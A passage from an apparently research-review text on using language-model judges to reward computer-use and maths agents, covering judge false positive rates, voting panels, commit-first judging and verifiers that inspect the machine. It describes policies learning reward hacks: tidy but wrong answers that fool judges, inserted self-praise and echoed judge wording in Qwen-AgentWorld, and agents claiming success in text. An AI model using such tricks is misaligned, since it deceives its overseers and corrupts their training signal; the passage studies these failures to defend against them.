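Wang and colleagues trained on 10,858 of the tasks, which raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 72.6%. Gains were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.0 points, on WebArena, a benchmark of websites that were not part of the training. The researchers first fine-tuned on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the smaller model scored only about 53% after that step, so its improvement came from the reinforcement learning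 that followed. They ran their largest experiments only once.

CUA-Gym shows that automated task writing with separately written checks can supply useful rewards for desktop software on a large scale. It does not show that a gate stabilises a self-evolving computer-use loop, because Wang and colleagues wrote all the tasks before training began, leaving no proposer that responds to the policy, and did not train a comparison model on tasks that skipped the filters. They also acknowledge that some scripts will still be too loose, and that a script which inspects only the final state can't tell a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. A policy could still find those weaknesses, but it could not cause the pipeline to produce more of them.

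### Whether judging becomes more lenient during training

The arithmetic implies that the FPR will rise over training even with a frozen judge, as the policy and the tasks move towards the judge's blind spots. For computer-use agents, the evidence for this is indirect. Sun and colleagues measured the precision of SEAgent's judge on OSWorld attempts, but did not track its FPR on the generated tasks from phase to phase. According to Wang and colleagues, an ablation in ZeroGUI confirmed that false-positive rewards destabilise training, but this does not show that false positives become more common as training proceeds.

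CUA-Gym's training curves come closest to testing whether verdicts drift from the truth. In runs on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, Wang and colleagues compared the training reward with the score on OSWorld-Verified and saw no sign that the two diverged. But the reward scripts and the tasks were both fixed, so this result provides little evidence about a loop in which one model judges tasks that another keeps changing. The figures that do show drift, R-Zero's falling label accuracy and the growing gap in *Survive or Collapse*, come from mathematics and code.

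Directly measuring whether the judge accepts a growing share of failed attempts would require saved attempts at the generated tasks from every round and an independent check of which attempts failed. If the share grows while the judge is frozen, the policy or the tasks have shifted toward cases the judge gets wrong. If the developers have retrained the judge, they can run the original version on the same attempts to see how much of the change comes from the judge.

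## How agents learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) directly measured whether a judge accepts more failures as training goes on, using a check that training could not influence. The study uses school mathematics, where comparing two numbers shows whether an answer is right. It involves no screens or software, so we can only infer how the results apply to computer-use agents.

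### A model that trains on its own verdicts

The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the main experiment the policy is Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and the same model is the judge. One iteration works like this:

1. The policy answers each of 128 training questions four times. It may return only a final answer and a trace of the working, with its extended reasoning switched off.
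2. The judge reads the question, the answer and the working, but has no answer key. It returns a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. The algorithm pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.
4. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy so that the accepted answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Most experiments run two iterations. A program then checks the policy's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the correct answers. Zhou calls this check the hidden anchor. Its results never appear in a prompt or affect a reward.

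The ban on extended reasoning is meant to produce many wrong answers that the judge might misgrade. Qwen3-4B gets only 21% of the test questions right under the ban, compared with 93% when it can reason freely.

### Where the gap comes from

Accuracy plays the part of the true success rate here. Subtracting it from the judged pass rate, accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR, leaves

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

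Before training, accuracy was 0.209, and the judge had a true positive rate of 0.964 and a false positive rate of 0.651. The judge should therefore accept 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716 of all answers, which matches the pass rate that Zhou measured. The pass rate exceeds accuracy by 0.515 − 0.008, or about 51 percentage points, where 0.515 is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted and 0.008 is the share that are right but rejected.

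Since the FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, which is 79 points here. This limit holds for every judge, and the more often a policy is wrong, the larger the gap can be.

By the same figures, only 28% of accepted answers are right, while 97% of rejected answers are wrong. If the training questions resemble the test questions and the four answers to each are independent, about 70% of preference pairs rank one wrong answer above another, and only 27% rank a right answer above a wrong one. The true shares will differ because real answers to the same question resemble each other, but much of the training must teach the agent what makes a wrong answer acceptable to the judge.

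### What training changed

After two iterations, the judged pass rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap of 73.5 points is close to the maximum possible, but 51 of those points existed before training, and training added about 23. When Zhou extended the runs to five iterations, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

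Because the same model answers the questions and judges the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient instead of changing the answers. To test this, Zhou had the original, frozen model score wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. For the eight-billion-parameter version, which began as the strictest judge, it rose from 44% to 93%. Since the judge was frozen, the increase came from changes in the answers. The newly accepted answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the old ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

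A control run used the same data and algorithm, DPO, but rewarded the policy for matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The gap therefore widened because of the judge's verdicts, not DPO. The small accuracy gain in the control run also shows that the policy could learn little in this restricted format, even from perfect verdicts.

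Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with GRPO, the algorithm that SEAgent and ZeroGUI use. The policies were smaller (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and wrote out their working, and separate frozen judges scored them. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 policy-judge pairings for which Wang logged it. Average accuracy on unseen problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when the reward was based on correct answers instead, so using the judge had limited its improvement. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judge's effect.

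One accepted answer with such an error was to a problem that asks how many pictures three people drew. The policy correctly finds that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters gave the solution a score of 0.82. A desktop agent might make an equivalent error by opening the right dialog and filling in every field, but never pressing "Save".

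Larger judges took longer to fool in Wang's runs. With the threshold set to accept 80% of right answers at the start, the false positive rate against the smaller policy rose from 45% to 99% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and from 27% to 86% for the three-billion version. Even the seven-billion version's rate roughly tripled, from 16% to 47%.

### Errors that also convince other judges

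A policy might have learned only the quirks of the model that judged it during training. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had taken no part in training. The table shows the mildest of the three runs. Its last two columns give the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), which is zero for a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | TPR − FPR before | TPR − FPR after |
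|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, same model as the policy | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of the first three, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Llama's false positive rate rose the least, by nine points, but it also rejected more right answers, as its true positive rate fell from 75% to 65%.

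The panel accepts an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it. After training, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, barely fewer than the 57% that Llama accepted alone. The panel's average over three runs was 65%.

The paper's explanation is that judges without an answer key all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are convincing and half are clumsy, and that each of three judges accepts 80% of the convincing ones and 20% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then has a false positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But they tend to be wrong about the same answers, so all three accept one 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26%, of the time. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, this rate rises to 0.8³, or 51%, even though the judges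 haven't changed.

Zhou proves more generally that if each judge becomes more likely to accept an output as its plausibility rises, no voting rule avoids the problem, as long as an additional "yes" can never turn acceptance into rejection. This covers unanimity, majority votes and averages. The proof assumes that judges share one scale of plausibility, which is only approximately true of real judges. A panel would still work if one member reliably rejected the convincing errors that the policy can produce.

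The measurements fit this account fairly well. Before training, independent judges with the false-positive rates in the table would have jointly accepted 24% of wrong answers, while the real panel accepted 44%. After training, the figures were 47% and 55%. The gap narrowed, as in the example, because by then each judge on its own accepted most wrong answers.

Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward did more damage. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the reward rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change. Training against Llama alone left a gap of 40 points, compared with 61 for self-judging on the same subset. Zhou counts that as a failed defence, but the reduction is still sizeable, partly because Llama was stricter to begin with.

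Judges share errors even when no policy is being trained to satisfy them. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and mixing model families did not remove the shared errors. Repeated votes on computer-use tasks, as in ZeroGUI, are even less varied when they all come from one model.

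Some exploits work less well against a stronger judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write overlong replies, repeat earlier turns word for word and offer several replies in parentheses. These tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, but they are matters of style, which a strong model can probably recognise more easily than a wrong sum in a tidy solution. Zhou's largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so that study doesn't show how a frontier model would have performed.

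### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen3-4B judge could solve 93% of these problems, so it could have caught nearly all of the errors. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem before scoring and to reject answers when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

The remedy that worked was to have the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison, then accept the policy's answer only if the two match. The policy's answer can stay in view throughout. This commit-first rule cut the false positive rate to 1.2%. On a subset with roughly 90 wrong answers, that is a drop from about 64 false acceptances to about one.

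Having the judge reach its answer independently works because it can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the policy. Its false positive rate (FPR) therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, about 7% here. The earlier instruction to solve the problem first produced an FPR ten times that limit, so the judge's solution must have depended on the answer in front of it, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

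The strictest version of the remedy hides the policy's answer from the judge until the judge has solved the problem. With this version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This stopped the verdicts from inflating, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic again stayed flat.

In some of these comparisons, part of the benefit may come from longer reasoning. In the runs with a Gemma policy, the judge that scored a shown answer could write up to 256 tokens (word fragments), while the judge that solved the problem without seeing the answer could write up to 2,048.

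Few developers seem to use the rule. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined 24 default judge set-ups in widely used evaluation software and found the rule in none of them. Nine include an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed for Zhou.

### When the judge cannot do the task

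The limit on the false positive rate (FPR) depends on how many tasks the judge can solve. If the judge solves 30% of tasks, the limit is 70%, so it could still accept most failed attempts.

Zhou saw this in programming. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 problems, a judge picked the one it judged best, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. This is selection instead of training, but it puts similar pressure on the judge. When the small model judged its own programs, the gap for the selected solutions was 59 points. Having the judge commit to its own solution first raised the gap to 64, because most of those solutions were wrong. With an eight-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. So even competent judges left a substantial gap on a task where correct answers can look different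 from each other.

Gozel ran a similar selection process on short Python functions, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The judge gave top marks to a program that also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch, and cited the faulty line as a reason for the perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of 96 candidates scored well but failed the hidden tests. Committing first reduced both counts to zero.

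On a second task, reading durations from text, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. The number of wrong but highly scored candidates rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. In one of the two runs, the candidates ended at the same hidden-test score as the judge's faulty solution, 0.667, because the selection process had reproduced the judge's mistake.

A test that takes little compute predicted some of these results. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times. Opus never solved the duration task and solved the interval task only once, so its clean result on the interval task may be partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times. Even when it judged without committing first, only 4 of the 96 candidates scored well while failing the hidden tests. The study covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a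 company that assesses automated evaluators. She has published the test suites and run records so others can check them.

### How far the finding reaches

The effect was small where policies were usually right. With extended reasoning, accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the model was right 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly too few answers. In one of the high-accuracy runs, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the gap stayed small because only about one answer in six was wrong.

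A self-evolving loop is likely to stay in the exposed range. If the proposer is rewarded most for tasks with a judged pass rate of 50%, and the judge is lenient overall, the policy will actually fail at least half the time, however capable it becomes. Zhou's experiment used fixed questions, so it did not test this.

The failure also doesn't occur in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat. The other two runs showed no inflation, so a team that trains only once could miss the problem by chance. In the three affected runs, the answers also became much longer, and the length limit cut off 40% to 44% of them, up from 14%. The Qwen policy's errors were short and tidy, so policies can evidently get wrong answers accepted in different ways.

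How far a learned exploit spreads to new tasks may depend on the kind of exploit. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. Habits of form spread much further. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. By analogy, an agent that learns to type a false file extension could do so in many programs, whereas a single misread screenshot would probably affect only the task it came from.

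A judge's wrong rejections can also affect how a model answers other questions. One judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained with it then refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it could previously name. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges shared the same bias against these answers.

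### Committing first on a desktop

Two people can correctly follow the same instruction to make a slide and produce different files. Exact matching then rejects good work, so the judge needs another criterion. Zhou mentions rubrics and executable tests as possibilities but did not try them.

In the most literal translation, the judge does the task on a second machine and compares the results. That can take as many steps as the attempt itself, and someone still has to decide which differences matter. It also gives up the main advantage claimed for systems like PAE, that checking a task is easier than doing it. For the PAE judge that could complete only 7.5% of its test tasks, the limit on the false positive rate would have been above 90%.

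A judge could instead write down the conditions a finished task must meet before seeing the attempt. For the green rectangle with 50% transparency, the conditions would be that the slide contains a rectangle, its fill is green, its transparency is 50%, and nothing else has changed. The judge would then look for evidence of each condition. An attempt that opens the transparency panel but leaves the value at zero fails the third condition, even if the open panel looks convincing.

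Parts of this already exist. CUA-Gym's pipeline writes its reward scripts before the trained agent attempts anything. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents on about 4,000 invented tasks in software environments simulated by a model. Each task had a generated verifier listing the expected end conditions. The agents' scores rose by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks, but the paper does not report how many failed attempts the verifiers accepted.

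The limit from mathematics does not apply to such lists, because the judge must still look at the attempt to decide whether each condition holds. A failed attempt that violates a single condition is accepted if the list omits that condition or if the judge misreads the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an omission is 10% and the chance of a misreading when the condition is listed is 20%. The FPR for such attempts is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, and training will favour the failures that are accepted for either reason. A script that reads the saved file removes most misreadings but can't check a condition missing from the list. A list can also be so narrow that the judge rejects a legitimate way of doing the task.

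### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo and colleagues also report an exploit from training the simulator itself, where the policy is the model that predicts what a terminal, website or desktop will show after an action. No agent carries out a task, but a language-model judge evaluates the policy's output in much the same way.

The judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the score is the average multiplied by five. During training, the policy began inserting praise into the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its scores without making the simulation more faithful.

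The researchers took three countermeasures:

- For part of the data, a program checks the prediction and awards either 0 or 25 points. This check counts for one part in ten of the reward, and the judge's ratings for nine.
- The judge's instructions single out content with only one correct form, such as the text of a file, and require an exact match there. Praise in such a passage earns nothing.
- Software extracts the predicted output before judging, so the judge never sees the policy's reasoning.

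The first measure looks weak on its own. If the 9:1 ratio is a weighting of the two scores, passing the program's check adds 2.5 points to the combined reward. Praise that raises the judge's average rating by one point adds 4.5, so the policy would gain from the praise even if it caused the check to fail. The exact-match rule and the extraction step probably do more to reduce the praise. Zuo and colleagues give no figures for how common the praise was or how much each measure reduced it.

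Computer-use agents can mislead a judge in a similar way, because they usually write text alongside their actions and can claim success without achieving it. According to *OSReward* (2026), judges of computer use rely more on that text than on the screen. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), the judge therefore sees only the instruction and the final screenshot.

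Hiding the text prevents one kind of exploit, but a policy can still exploit the judge's other errors. In a robotics experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model rewarded a policy based on images and the task instruction. The policy learned to exploit the model's false positives and never assembled the part. Adding a rule-based anchor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rules can also be wrong. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that when people rechecked attempts on which a computer-use benchmark's rules and a model judge disagreed, they sided with the judge more often than with the rules.

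## What judges of computer use miss, and why correcting for their errors is hard

A judge that reads every screenshot perfectly will still make mistakes, because the screen doesn't show the computer's full state. The file on disk can differ from the document in the window. A settings dialog can show a ticked box that takes effect only after the user confirms it. A background process can stop without changing anything visible. For this reason, *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop environments for training agents, pairs each application with a program that reads the application's state directly, including preferences, plugins, history and files.

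### One unsaved document, three judges

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than CUA-Gym, includes an example in its judge's instructions. The task is to open report.docx in LibreOffice Writer, change the title to "2026 Q1 Sales Review" and save the file. An agent might change the title and stop without saving.

A judge that looks at the final screenshot sees the right document with the right title and will probably accept the attempt. Writer marks unsaved changes with a small icon, but a judge can easily miss it in a scaled-down image.

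A judge that sees the whole trajectory, meaning all the screenshots and actions, can detect that the agent never pressed "Save", so it does better on this attempt. But it still infers the result from the actions. If the agent presses "Save" and then cancels the dialog for choosing a file format, the trajectory contains a save command but the file still has the old title, and the judge could accept a failure. A judge that looks for the "Save" step would also reject a success if the agent edited the file with a terminal command instead of in Writer.

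A judge that inspects the machine can open the saved file, read the old title and reject the attempt. However, it must not change the evidence, because if it saves or closes the document during the inspection, it may complete the task for the agent.

The first judge sees only the final screen, so it can't distinguish attempts that end on identical screens. Suppose 100 attempts end on the same screen, and the agent saved the file in 60 of them. The judge can accept all 100, reject all 100, or accept some at random. In each case it accepts saved and unsaved attempts at the same rate, so TPR minus FPR is zero for this group, and the policy can't learn to save from the judge's verdicts. If the system also gives shorter successes a higher reward, as MobileGUI-RL does, it will favor the attempts that skip saving.

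### Measured error rates

*CUARewardBench* (2025) is a test set for judges of computer use, with 139 successful and 133 failed attempts by seven agents at OSWorld tasks. People labelled the attempts and counted those with harmful side effects as failures. The researchers tested seven vision-language models as judges, with three prompt templates. They analysed 53 wrong verdicts and attributed 36% to faulty reasoning and 30% to misreading the image. General-purpose models made better judges than models specialised for computer use.

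The best method in *CUARewardBench* combines several models and prompts and requires them to agree. It was right about 89.8% of the attempts it accepted and 93.3% of those it rejected. If it gave a verdict on all 272 attempts, its TPR would be about 94% and its FPR about 11%. But no whole numbers of accepted and rejected attempts that add up to 272 give exactly these percentages, so the method may have left disputed attempts undecided, which would make the estimated TPR and FPR too favourable.

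Half of the test attempts were successes, which also raises the measured precision. If the judge's true and false positive rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 49% on a policy that succeeds 10% of the time. The test excluded tasks that no agent had completed, on which every acceptance is false.

*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five models as judges, giving them only the instruction and the final screenshot. It compared their judgments with each benchmark's own verdict on whether the attempt had succeeded.

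| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

These figures are overall accuracy, so they don't separate false positives from false negatives. They are also less impressive given how often agents fail. In a later paper, the same two researchers measured an untrained agent that succeeded on 8% of macOSWorld tasks, 33% of Windows Agent Arena tasks and 28% of OSWorld tasks. If the attempts in *CUAAudit* came from a similar agent, a judge that rejected every attempt would score 92%, 67% and 72%. No judge in the table beats 92% on macOSWorld, and the small models barely match the other two baselines. The high macOSWorld scores may therefore reflect how rarely agents succeed there, rather than how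 easy the screens are to judge.

Sumyk and Kosovan attribute much of the disagreement between judges to hidden state, background effects and brief interface changes that one screenshot can't capture. They suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a verdict needs more evidence. This would miss errors that all the judges make, which could include accepting an unsaved document because it looks finished.

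Newer judges can produce far fewer false positives. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a false positive rate near zero for its Universal Verifier, compared with at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. Giving the two older judges the Universal Verifier's underlying model improved them only modestly, so most of the difference comes from how the judge works. The Universal Verifier also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so its low rate is not the result of rejecting everything.

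### Voting and missed successes

Yang and colleagues have ZeroGUI's judge vote repeatedly on each attempt, and *VeriCUA* takes the majority of four votes when it tests this method in its comparison. A stricter rule accepts an attempt only if all votes are positive, which lowers the false positive rate but also rejects more real successes.

In an invented example, each vote accepts a successful attempt 90% of the time. One failure in five has a hidden cause, such as an unsaved file, and each vote accepts these failures 95% of the time. The other failures are visible, and each vote accepts them 5% of the time. Votes on the same attempt are otherwise independent.

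| Rule | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 90% | 23% | 0.67 |
| At least three of four | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
| All four | 66% | 16% | 0.49 |

Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all the random errors on visible failures, but it leaves most of the errors on hidden failures because every vote lacks the same evidence. The judge also rejects a third of the successes under this rule. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one accepted success falls from 53% to 42%. GRPO also trains the policy away from a rejected success whenever the judge accepts another attempt in the group.

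Using different models doesn't give the judge the evidence it lacks. Panels of different models also share errors that a policy can learn to exploit, as the mathematics experiments showed.

### Judges that look inside the machine

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a judge called VAGEN that is itself a computer-use agent. It works in three stages and stops once it has enough evidence:

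1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and opinions, which can be wrong.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it retrieves earlier screenshots.
3. If it still can't decide, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the software with mouse and keyboard.

The researchers compared VAGEN with other judges on 361 OSWorld tasks, with every judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges scored attempts by two agents, the small UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers report precision, recall (which is the TPR) and accuracy, which together determine the FPR. The table gives both rates, measured against human verdicts.

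| Judge | Main evidence | TPR, UI-TARS | FPR, UI-TARS | TPR, Claude | FPR, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Final screenshot | 53% | 10% | 73% | 24% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 79% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| ProRe | Probing by a second agent | 82% | 9% | 91% | 19% |
| VAGEN | Screenshots, then probing | 90% | 5% | 95% | 11% |

The FPRs are approximate, partly because the published figures imply slightly different numbers of true successes for different judges.

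The judge that saw only the final screenshot missed almost half of the small agent's successes. Missing evidence evidently causes false negatives as well as false positives, since a cautious judge rejects what it can't confirm. Showing the judge more screenshots mainly recovered missed successes and hardly changed the false positive rate. VAGEN lowered both the false positive and false negative rates.

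Every judge's false positive rate was at least twice as high on the stronger agent's failures. This is probably because a strong agent's failures look more like success, for example when it gets only one detail wrong. The judges might also be lenient towards Claude's attempts because they run on the same model. A judge's error rates can differ greatly between agents, so the rates developers measure before training may not hold afterwards.

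When Cui and colleagues removed the judge's three tools for probing the machine, its accuracy on the small agent's attempts, measured against OSWorld's scripts, dropped from 85.0% to 79.2%. Removing only the shell and Python lowered accuracy by half a point, while removing the mouse and keyboard lowered it by about four. This means much of the missing evidence could be reached with a few clicks in the software. VAGEN took an average of 15 to 17 steps to reach a verdict, compared with 28.5 for Claude to attempt a task.

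The researchers also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 generated desktop tasks, using each judge in turn. The agent's success on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe. The other judges produced smaller gains. The researchers fixed the tasks in advance, so this experiment doesn't show how VAGEN would perform with a proposer that responds to its verdicts.

OSWorld's scripts also make errors. Cui and colleagues checked every attempt that the scripts had accepted and found no false positives. But two annotators agreed that 34 of Claude's attempts that the scripts had rejected, about a fifth of the rejections, had succeeded. In one case, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands, but the script recognised only the usual route through the settings. A judge that accepts such an attempt is marked wrong when the script is the reference.

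### VeriCUA: learning what to check

Inspecting the machine helps only if the judge looks in the right place. In one case from *VeriCUA*, the task was to disable the Presenter Console, a setting in the slide editor Impress. An untrained judge asked for a check of the setting without saying where to find it, and the search failed after nine steps. The search took only two steps when the trained judge named the menu.

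VeriCUA splits the work between two models, a judge and a probe. The judge writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any condition is violated, it rejects the attempt. If all are satisfied, it accepts. Otherwise, it sends the unresolved conditions to the probe, which inspects the live machine for up to 15 steps and reports back. The judge can request two such rounds. The probe's instructions forbid it from saving, editing or deleting anything.

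Wang and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate about 1,270 successful checks by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning on OSWorld attempts, with rewards based on the benchmark's scripts:

- A correct verdict earns 1 without probing and 0.7 with it.
- A wrong verdict earns −0.7 without probing and −0.3 with it.
- An unresolved or unreadable verdict earns −1.

If the judge would be right with probability *c* from the screenshots alone and *d* after probing, its expected reward is 1.7*c* − 0.7 without probing and *d* − 0.3 with it. If *d* is 90%, the judge should therefore probe only when *c* is below about 76%.

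The trained judge has four billion parameters. On OSWorld, it agreed with the scripts 74.1% of the time when it could not probe and 82.0% when it could use both rounds. Its average across desktop, mobile and web tests was 74.1%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with two worked examples in its prompt.

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that strategy matters more than model size is too strong for the desktop, where untrained GPT-5.4 scored 81.9% and the untrained small judge scored 73.7%. Training brought the small judge up to GPT-5.4's level there, while using less than half as much text and image data for probing. The trained small judge's lead in accuracy comes from the other two environments.

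The gains for agents were modest. Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter agent on 206 OSWorld tasks and tested it on those tasks plus 74 new ones that involve several applications. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in four tries.

| Judge supplying the reward | All 280 tasks | 74 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| ZeroGUI | 45.4% | 20.3% |
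| VeriCUA, untrained | 45.7% | 20.3% |
| VeriCUA, trained | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The trained judge's advantage over the untrained one is four tasks out of 280, a difference that could be due to chance. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, repeatedly trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent and found that results varied widely with the choice of training data and from run to run. They estimate that, with this much variation, a single-run improvement of the size usually published would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

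The researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with the scripts' verdicts while the agent was training. The trained judge agreed with the scripts 81.4% of the time, and they put its false-negative rate at 4.6%, so missed successes and unresolved verdicts account for at most five of the 18.6 points of disagreement. In the rest, at least 13.6% of all verdicts, the judge must have accepted attempts that the scripts rejected. Even this judge therefore had a false-positive rate of at least 14% by the scripts' standard, although some of those attempts may have been real successes that the scripts missed. Training on the scripts' verdicts could also teach the judge to repeat the scripts' mistakes.

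Lists of conditions also make false negatives more likely. If a judge correctly recognises each of four conditions 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it recognises all four only 81% of the time. Conditions can also be too narrow, and VeriCUA's instructions warn the judge against overly strict ones. *WebGym* suggests treating generated rubrics as soft guidance, for example by training a judge that considers both the rubric and the original instruction. This would let the judge accept an unexpected but valid solution, though it would also leave more room to excuse a real failure.

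### Correcting the reward with a formula

If developers can't remove a judge's errors, they might measure how often it errs and adjust the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* tries this with a judge that sees only the final screenshot.

Let *v* be the verdict, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. On average, a successful attempt receives a *v* equal to the TPR, and a failed one receives a *v* equal to the FPR. The aim is a corrected reward *a* × *v* + *b* that averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures, so

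*a* × TPR + *b* = 1

*a* × FPR + *b* = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a* = 1 / (TPR − FPR), and the second then gives *b* = −FPR / (TPR − FPR). The result is

corrected reward = (*v* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The paper writes this as (*v* − *e*₋) / *D*, where *e*₋ is the false-positive rate, *e*₊ is the false-negative rate and *D* = 1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋. The two formulas are the same because *e*₊ = 1 − TPR, which makes *D* equal to TPR − FPR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) earlier developed corrections for the same two kinds of error in general language-model training, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

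With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.8 = −0.125. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a success and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for a failure.

To estimate the two rates, the researchers set aside 20 tasks for each of 42 applications on each operating system and labelled the outcomes. They then trained UI-TARS with PPO, an older algorithm that predicts the expected reward.

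| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The corrected rewards did better in every comparison. The paper's conclusion says that raw verdicts slightly reduced success on OSWorld, but its results show a gain of at least ten points.

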